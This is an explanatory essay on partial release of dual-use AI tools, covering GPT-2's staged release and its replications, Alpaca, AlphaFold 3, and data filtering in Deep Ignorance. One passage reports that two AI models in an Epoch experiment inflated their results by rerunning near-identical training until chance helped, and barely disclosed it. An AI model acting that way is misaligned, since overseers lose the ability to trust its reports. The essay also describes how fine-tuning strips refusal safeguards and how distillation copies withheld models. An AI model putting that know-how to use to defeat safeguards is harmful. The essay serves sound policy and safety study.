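# Partial release of dual-use AI tools: what is withheld and what that achieves

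## What partial release means and which parts of an AI tool can be withheld

In 2023, four computer scientists at Stanford University built a system that estimates where a photograph was taken. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location on a test set of 5,000 street scenes. It also won all six games against one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from Google Street View images. The group published its code and a detailed description of its method but withheld the trained model, citing the risk of misuse.

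Partial release means publishing some components of a tool or finding while withholding, weakening or delaying others. It raises the hardest questions with dual-use work, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that helps a journalist check where a photo comes from can help a stalker in the same way. Partial release relies on the difference between a description and an artifact, which is a usable product of research such as a trained model, a dataset or working code. Readers of the Stanford paper, for example, learn how to build a photo locator, but without the trained model they would still have to build it themselves.

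The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, ran a project on publication norms, meaning what AI researchers should publish and how. It took the term "partial release" from national security practice in the United States, where officials may release a sensitive document whole, release it in part or hold it back, and named it as a strategy to explore for machine learning. Its guidance treats which parts to publish, when, to whom and under what terms of use as separate decisions. There are several options for timing. In a staged release, weaker versions come out first and stronger ones later, while the developer watches for misuse. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019. A timed release has a date announced in advance. An "evented" release waits for an outside trigger, such as a rival group coming close to the same result.

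AI researchers commonly leave parts out of their releases, often without any concern about misuse. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a review of AI models for satellite imagery, found that 39% of papers released no trained model, and that 19% of all the papers released code but no model. An outsider can tell little about the reason from what is missing. For example, two other papers from 2026 both released code without trained models. *Poison-then-Hide*, which studies an attack on image models, cites misuse as the reason. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching*, which presents a method for generating images, answers "not applicable" to the question about safeguards on its conference checklist.

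### The parts of an AI tool

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), still the usual starting point, sorts the parts of an AI system into overlapping groups: the model itself, the material outsiders need to judge its risks (training data, documentation, test results), and the material they need to rebuild it (a technical paper, the training code, the settings of the training run). Developers withhold the risk material because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy, and the rebuilding material because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse. The paper also places whole releases on a six-step scale: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, accessible to other software through an interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides the same material into 17 components. Eight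 parts are enough for questions of misuse.

| Part | What it lets its holder do | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Understand the method and try to reimplement it | Code, data, computing power, skill |
| Training code | Repeat the training procedure | Data and computing power |
| Training data | Train the same model or a different one; look for bias | A training method and computing power |
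| Weights | Run the model, study it, alter it | Code to run it and suitable hardware |
| Inference code | Run a trained model | The weights |
| Prompts and scaffolding | Get specialised work out of a general model | Access to a capable model |
| Evaluation questions | Check the developer's claims; measure rival models | A model to test |
| Generated outputs | See what the tool can do; in bulk, train an imitation | A model to train |

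Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, the expensive step in which a program repeatedly adjusts them against examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a person who downloads the finished weights avoids. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, which can remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests.

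Even so, the weights are only part of the tool. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as also including the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can read), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. People who have such a model can train it further, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that they cannot rebuild it with a different mix of data or a different architecture unless they have materials from earlier in the process. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a part is available and whether a given person can use it. It calculates that running Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost some $200,000 before the cost of servers. That price would stop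 most individuals from running their own copy, but it is a weak obstacle in general because people can rent the chips or use smaller models. The paper notes that small versions of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run on a personal computer.

Developers withhold training data more often than any other part, according to *The Model Openness Framework*. They can also release some data without releasing all of it, and the Partnership on AI suggests publishing a small dataset that lets others evaluate the results. Code can also be released in part. A script that trains a model on one graphics chip, or GPU, carries much less potential for misuse than one that spreads the work over hundreds. Code that depends on a company's private software libraries hardly runs for outsiders, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, so it is in effect withheld even when it is published.

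*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* argues that releasing its code without a trained model poses little risk, because training a competitive image generator would take multiple GPU-days for each dataset. A GPU-day is one chip running for one day, and anyone can rent it. Withholding the model does create an obstacle, but only one of time and money, and it shrinks as chips get cheaper.

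Prompts and scaffolding have become more important as general-purpose models have improved. A prompt is the input a user gives to a model. Scaffolding is software around the model that helps it do a task, for instance by giving it access to a calculator or a search engine. *Not Where You Think* (2026) shows that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can infer where someone took an ordinary photo from the visual content alone. The researchers withheld their tools for collecting images on a large scale and their prompts optimised for doxing (exposing someone's private details), but they had no special model to withhold. The parts they withheld are probably among the easiest to rebuild, since a prompt takes some trial and error but no training run.

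Evaluation questions and outputs are mostly harmless by comparison. Developers have a separate reason to keep test questions private, which is that a model that has seen them in training gets an inflated score. Readers can learn something about what a tool can do from sample outputs, although Solaiman points out that developers can cherry-pick them. Large numbers of outputs can also serve as training data. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so if a developer withholds the weights but lets people collect answers freely, they can still train a model to imitate the withheld one.

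By 2026, writers on release were discussing the conditions of access as much as which parts to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats openness as a spectrum. It places staged release and gated access between full release and no release. Gated access gives a component only to people the developer has approved. The paper uses the model GLM-5.3 as an example: vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access through an API followed, and the full weights came last. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further and separates the choice of which artifact to publish from who may obtain the capability.

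Withholding part of a tool is different from restricting its use. A developer that serves its model through an API withholds the weights but gives users much of the model's ability. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does nearly the reverse. It releases the weights, code and every training dataset, but users must download the model through a page that records their agreement to a use policy. Because it withholds no component, the release is not partial in the sense used here.

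### Why authors split a release

A researcher who feared misuse above all else could publish nothing, but most researchers have reasons to publish. Science depends on others being able to check results, and the Stanford group said it released its code for academic validation. This allows only a limited check, because outsiders can read how the system works but must train their own copy to test the reported numbers.

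Credit matters as well, especially to people early in their careers. The Partnership on AI worried about researchers who keep quiet out of caution and then see someone else get the recognition. It considered having them publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that it existed. Defence is another reason to publish, because people who work on countermeasures need to understand the threat. A public description also lets others notice risks that the authors missed.

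Partial release is a compromise between the benefits of openness and the risk of misuse, but commercial interest can lead a developer to withhold the same parts. The Partnership on AI lists among its problem scenarios a company whose restrictive policy "claims to be motivated by responsible publication" but really protects its intellectual property. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that developers may have legitimate commercial and privacy reasons for withholding parts, and ask only that they state precisely which parts an "open" release contains.

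### Terms from software security

Security researchers have faced the same choice for much longer. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit. A patch is the software change that fixes it, but publishing the patch also shows attentive readers where the vulnerability was. A proof of concept, or PoC, is code that demonstrates that an attacker can exploit the vulnerability. A PoC may only crash the program or may be a complete attack, so a researcher can publish a weak one and withhold a strong one.

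The standard compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This works because someone, such as Microsoft or Apple, is responsible for the repair. The Partnership on AI noted that machine learning often has no such party. If a lab finds a way to make realistic fake video, the weakness is in human vision, and no company can patch it. The lab could tell researchers who build detectors, but it would have to decide who counts as one, and asking around for the right people may reveal the discovery. Without a patch to mark the end of the delay, a lab that withholds a model has to decide alone what would make it safe to publish.

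### A barrier, or a transfer of responsibility

One hypothesis is that partial release makes misuse harder or slower. In the Partnership on AI's view, such strategies will often fail to prevent harmful use permanently, but they make it more difficult and inconvenient, reduce the number of people with the means and the motivation, and allow time to prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. Such a substitute could be a replication, a leak or a rival's release. Risk analysts use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withholding can prevent no more harm than the release would have added, which may be very little where good substitutes exist.

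The other hypothesis is that partial release mainly moves responsibility. An author who publishes the code but withholds the weights can say that whoever trained the harmful copy is responsible for it. Under this hypothesis, withholding the weights changes who is blamed for misuse but may hardly change what people are able to do. Something similar happens with open-weight models, where Tse and colleagues write that the burden of managing risk shifts downstream to users and communities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes. It is harder to establish whether withholding part of a tool shifts responsibility in the same way. Both hypotheses can also be true of a single release, which might delay attackers by a month and permanently protect its author from blame.

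To judge a partial release, it helps to ask what is missing, what it would take to rebuild it, who could do that, and how soon. The Partnership on AI wanted researchers to ask similar questions before publishing, such as whether likely misusers have the necessary computing power, data and skill, and how soon another group would make the same discovery.

The release of the Stanford photo locator leaves out the weights. Rebuilding them would take a large collection of photos with known locations, computing time and some experience in machine learning. None of that is secret. One version of the system started from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had already published, and learned from over four million images from Flickr and Wikipedia.

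Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team could very likely retrain the system, but an ordinary user could not. However, Tse and colleagues warn that one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for everyone else to download. A rebuilt model would spread the same way, so one competent person willing to share it may be enough to give the other groups access.

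The last question is how soon others could do what the withheld system does. By October 2026, a little over three years after the Stanford paper, *Not Where You Think* had shown general reasoning models doing a version of the same job, so a person who wants to locate a stranger's photo no longer has to rebuild the system or wait for its weights. This result does not establish that the models are as accurate as the withheld system.

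## Publishing the method and withholding the trained model

When the Stanford group published its photo locator without the weights, it left anyone who wanted a copy to train one. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, gives a crude identity for what that involves:

trained model = code + data + compute

A person who has the paper and the code still needs training data and compute (processing power), and extra compute does not make up for missing data. The protection from withholding a trained model therefore depends on how hard the data and compute are to get. For GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, the data was text from public web pages, and anyone could collect something similar. The main barrier was the price of the compute, roughly $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider.

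The identity does not account for skill. Training a large model involves many small decisions, such as how much data to use and how fast to adjust the weights. A paper may not explain all of them, and a person who gets them wrong ends up with a worse model for the same money.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. A model that does this well can also write, because a program can give it an opening and keep adding words that the model rates as likely. Given two sentences about a herd of unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a plausible news report that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training, compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model.

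Cameron, Shevlane's pseudonym for a senior OpenAI employee, recalled staff wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some asked the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists the misuses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of abuse and spam.

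On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, along with the smallest of the model's four versions and code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code. It released the larger versions over the next nine months.

| Parameters | When OpenAI published the weights | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | None |
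| 355 million | May 2019 | About 3 months |
| 774 million | August 2019 | About 6 months |
| 1,558 million | November 2019 | Almost 9 months |

In February, OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. The company only started calling it a staged release in May.

A staged release could work only until someone else released an equivalent, and OpenAI had reason to expect that. In January 2019 a Google team published a related design and mentioned writing long, realistic articles as one exciting application. Cameron told Shevlane that the Google post influenced the decision, because OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did.

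### How others rebuilt it

GPT-2's training code was the first of the withheld parts to have a public substitute. In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, presented Grover, a family of models much like GPT-2 that they had begun in April and trained specifically to write fake news. They kept the largest versions off the public internet, though the lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent them to researchers who emailed him. They published all their training code, so anyone who wanted to train a model of this class now had the code to do it.

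In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project during a vacation, and had never worked with this type of model or with Google's chips. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". It gave him the structure of the model, and he wrote the code to read the data and run the training. He thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if they had the compute.

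Leahy's copy was the right size but much weaker than the original. Zellers thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably some wrong settings. Zellers guessed that another month and more money for collecting text would have made the results far better. This suggests that skill mattered, but that Leahy, an undergraduate, was about a month short of having enough.

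Leahy had the data and compute he needed to copy GPT-2, but he never published his model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how propagandists might use it, which persuaded him only a little. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that works on the safety of very advanced AI, changed his mind. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that more dangerous models would come, and that by then AI researchers should be in the habit of letting a cautious colleague take their time. Leahy agreed at once because he did not want to become a famous example of someone breaking that norm.

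OpenAI had no such conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University who had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply. OpenAI wrote in its August update that nobody had yet publicly released a model of 1,558 million parameters, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Gokaslan and Cohen published their own model of that size. On most tests of how well a model predicts text, it did slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version of GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

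In September a team at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to control. Users could, for example, ask for text in the style of the Reddit page on conspiracy theories. Some AI researchers had argued that GPT-2 was a poor tool for propagandists because they could not control what it wrote, so CTRL was in this respect more worrying than the model OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI released its largest version in November. Cameron admitted that the number of similar models already in circulation had contributed to the decision.

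The students did not pay for their compute. Leahy had almost given up because the chips Google lent him through a free programme for researchers had too little memory. When he mentioned this in his feedback, Google offered him a far larger cluster. He valued what he used at around $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of free Google compute, most of it wasted, because the first of the ten models they trained was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could have done the job for under $10,000.

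According to Gokaslan, Google's motive was commercial. Programmers write the code for a large model to suit a particular kind of chip, so a GPT-2 copy that ran on Google's chips would draw later researchers to the same hardware. Google's competitor Nvidia published code in August for training even larger models on Nvidia chips, but withheld the weights of the 8.3-billion-parameter model it had trained. Students could overcome a cost of $25,000 to $50,000, which should have been a serious obstacle, because the companies that sold the compute wanted people to train such models.

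### How much delay this bought

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The dates fit the upper end of that range better than the lower. The Brown copy came out just over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and CTRL after about seven. The only earlier candidates are Grover, whose largest version was not public until September, and Leahy's copy, which was weak and stayed private.

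Someone who could only download a model had to wait six months, but someone able to train one had a much shorter wait. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 shortly after the announcement, and the Grover project took about two months. An assistant professor at New York University told a reporter that one person with enough compute could reproduce the results in a month or two. When Clark tried to persuade Leahy, he cited Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea, but a government that wanted this model could easily have paid for the compute and had a copy by spring. The release made a real difference only to people with neither the skill nor the money to train a model, and they may not have been the ones to worry about most.

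Courtesy also accounts for some of the six months. Hugging Face announced that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did, and one employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia held back its weights to avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron. Shevlane argues that companies can coordinate delays more easily than universities because managers can block a publication. This argument has some merit, although Salesforce, also a company, still released CTRL.

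OpenAI wanted the time to study and prepare for the risks, and it made modest progress. By August its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Methods for detecting machine-written text were a little over 90% accurate. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so detection was still inadequate by that standard when the Brown copy appeared.

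In November OpenAI reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared. Either the delay had helped or the risk had been small to begin with. The Brown copy had by then been public for over two months without visible harm, which is some evidence that the risk was small, though that is a short time.

### Safety, licences and money as reasons to withhold

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine learning researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased to see someone rehearse a cautious release, even of a model that was not especially risky. Cameron said that OpenAI was worried about misuse but also wanted to break symbolically with the habit of publishing everything, so that researchers would have some practice by the time it mattered.

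Developers can use safety as a cover for self-interest, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. Crootof proposes that developers say what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reason is credible. This was hard to judge in two later releases because each had at least two plausible reasons for withholding part of the work.

The first is Alpaca, a small instruction-following model that researchers at Stanford announced in March 2023. They started with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers under a non-commercial licence, and fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The group published the examples and its code, but not the weights.

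The Stanford group gave safety as one reason for withholding Alpaca's weights, and it soon took down its public demonstration, partly because the model made things up. But Stanford was also not entirely free to release the weights, because Alpaca was a modified version of Meta's LLaMA. The group said it had asked Meta for guidance on releasing Alpaca. Later it published only the difference between its weights and Meta's, which is useless without a copy of LLaMA. This makes sense as a way to respect Meta's licence, but it would be an odd safety measure, because LLaMA had leaked online before Alpaca appeared.

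Others imitated Alpaca within days. A developer named Eric Wang published a version that others could train within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Before the end of March, the software company Databricks had used Stanford's examples to train a similar model, Dolly, on top of GPT-J, an older open-weight model. Stanford had published the code and the data, and the remaining compute cost very little. The expensive step was the original training of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid for, and withholding Alpaca's weights did nothing to protect LLaMA.

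AlphaFold 3 took longer to copy. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built it to predict the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a detailed outline of the algorithm but no code or weights. Scientists could use the model through a free website, but only for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. Many protested, and within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use inside six months. In November it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied.

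DeepMind consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, so safety may have played a part. But Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, and the terms of the November release fit that interest closely, since they admit university biologists but exclude pharmaceutical companies. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons would be unlikely to divide users this way, although requiring people to apply for the weights does at least discourage anonymous users.

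By then outsiders had built their own versions. The American start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September 2024, four months after the paper, and the Chinese company Baidu released another at around the same time. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. An OpenAI employee had once told Shevlane that DeepMind's earlier AlphaFold relied more on "algorithmic secret sauce" than on compute. The AlphaFold 3 paper described much of the method, and the most important data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Professional teams still needed some months of engineering and a moderate amount of compute to build a comparable model. Once they had released their own, the commercial restrictions on AlphaFold 3 were much less effective.

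### What compute protects now

Training a model like GPT-2 costs far less than it did in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, using 32 of Google's chips for a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). He could beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips, for around $73. By March 2026 the record time on his public project was down to two hours. At these prices, withholding GPT-2's weights would do little to stop others from training a comparable model.

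Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $50,000 now would cost $8,000 in two years and about $500 in five. A $100 million run would take ten years to fall to $10,000, which Gokaslan thought was enough for a patient person to copy GPT-2. The rate comes from one small model and may not hold for others. Still, compute protects the largest models much better, because their training runs would take years longer to become affordable and no cloud company lends a student chip time worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

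GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was an early test. It took at least ten times as much compute as GPT-2, and Shevlane describes OpenAI's strategy as a "compute moat", which meant building something too expensive for most people to copy and then controlling how they used it. Leahy again tried to copy OpenAI's model, this time with a volunteer group called EleutherAI. Google could not lend them enough chips, and by December 2020 they were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company moving into cloud computing, offered them its hardware in return for help testing it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries. In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

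Cameron had called the compute barrier "tiny" and expected it to last a year at most, but it held volunteers back for longer. It did little to stop large companies. DeepMind, Huawei and several others soon trained models of GPT-3's class, and kept them private or sold access to them. Only a few companies had enough compute to do this, but keeping such a model from the public still depended on all of them choosing not to publish the weights.

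By 2026 several companies with enough compute were choosing to publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level at the start of September. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

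Lags of this size have occurred before. Measured the same way, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public data, but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so three months may be somewhat too low an estimate. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

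These numbers do not measure how long it takes to rebuild a particular withheld model. Moonshot, for example, did not reconstruct Claude from a published method. But the effect is much the same for someone who wants a capability and does not care whose model provides it. That person cannot afford to train a leading model but does not need to, because another company will probably release one for free within three to ten months.

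Companies that withhold weights suspect some rivals of training on the withheld models' answers. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes the accusations that American companies and agencies have made against Chinese developers, and Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, owed its progress to original work on the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences against this kind of copying. This supports Moonshot's reply but doesn't prove it, because a developer can train on answers it collected before the defences were strengthened.

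### Withholding the method instead

A developer can also keep the method secret. This would have achieved little for GPT-2, because its basic techniques were already published. Shevlane observes that AI research mostly advances in small steps, with many groups working on nearly the same thing, so few papers contain a secret that others could not soon work out. But some do contain a new idea, and an experiment from October 2026 roughly indicates how hard such an idea is to recover.

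*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked two leading AI models to invent a training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that technique. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

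OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, after correcting for the fact that its technique made training much slower. Without that correction, the figure is 35%. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups. Anyone who relied on these models to rediscover a secret method would have had to check everything the models reported.

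AI models did better in another experiment. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which AI models tried to train a small GPT-2-style model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 worked without the internet for almost nine days and reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. However, Prime Intellect notes that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

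The two results are compatible. An AI model can apparently recover much of a secret that combines known techniques well, but much less of one that rests on a new idea. It would be rash to rely on this difference for long, because Epoch tested only one method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Human researchers in rival laboratories may have the same idea anyway, and the test did not measure how quickly they would.

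Epoch also tried the task on models that already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, did best by rebuilding part of the method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published score even when given the full paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and implementing them remain bottlenecks. The lack of working code therefore still hinders a person who depends on AI agents, just as it hindered Leahy, who spent 200 hours in 2019 and produced a weaker model.

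## Publishing a model with a component or a subject left out

A developer can also publish the weights and leave out something else. Microsoft did this in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot modelled on GPT-2. The company worried about offensive replies, so it left out the code that retrieves the model's replies.

Shevlane argues that leaving out the code could not separate good uses from bad ones. Users could generate no text, harmless or offensive, until they found a substitute online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Substitutes were probably not hard to find, because OpenAI had already published code for generating text with GPT-2. Shevlane grants that people determined enough to look for the code might on average behave more responsibly than others, but someone who wanted offensive replies could look just as hard.

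Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" where users can do only good things with a model. They know either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. Facts are easier to divide. For example, a police dog can reveal that a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A language model usually has no separate part for harmful work, because the same weights produce both poems and spam. Shevlane therefore prefers an API, which lets the developer keep the whole model and decide which uses to allow.

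The argument works well against missing code, because every use of a model requires that code. It is less clearly right about missing training data, because a model trained without data on one subject runs normally and may be bad at only that subject.

### Removing a subject from the training data

A language model learns virology, or any other subject, from documents in its training data. A developer who does not want the model to learn the subject can remove those documents before training, which is called data filtering. This is hard to do well because a modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read.

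*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of leaving a subject out. The researchers included members of EleutherAI, which had earlier tried to copy GPT-3, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted a model that knew little about subjects related to biological weapons but was otherwise just as capable.

The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small AI classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter discarded any document that scored above a set threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

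The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocklist terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, including many harmless ones.

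The group tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so the group dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

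This result counts against the strictest form of Shevlane's argument. Someone who downloads the filtered model can still use it for history or law but will get poor answers about one dangerous subject. However, the models were small and weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the test covered factual questions rather than practical help with a weapon.

### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

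Developers more often train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The model learns not to use the relevant knowledge, which stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others, who describe the effect of such late training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. These safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights.

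A filtered model has much less hidden knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models held up through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The experiment ended there, so the models' limit is unknown.

Harmless training can also damage a safeguard. Companies routinely train open-weight models further on their own documents, which may accidentally weaken the models' defences. In the experiment, training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. The same training did not restore the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

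In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the rate Karpathy paid to train his GPT-2. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. The group published its models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents that its filters had removed.

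The filtered models could still use information that a user supplied. The group had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the group had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, and a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied text, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

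A filtered model can still use sensitive facts it is given, and a company that keeps its weights private could turn this weakness into an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could serve the filtered model to everyone but connect it to a database of sensitive facts only for trusted users. This would largely limit the sensitive capabilities to trusted users, but only as long as the weights stay private.

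The group also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses.

Filtering seems to suit only some kinds of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, filtering would have been little use for GPT-2, because the fake news and spam that worried OpenAI require fluent writing and hardly any special knowledge.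 It would not have helped with the Stanford photo locator either, because locating photos is its only skill, so Shevlane's argument holds for both models.

Later evidence about language models is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group also reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, but a third found that filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The reason is hard to determine because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed. The few documents that a filter misses could also do more damage in a larger model, which can learn more from each one, although Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question.

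### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. The model works somewhat like a language model but learns from DNA instead of text. It can predict whether a mutation causes disease and write new DNA sequences. The institute published the weights, code and training data, but it had deliberately left out of that data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

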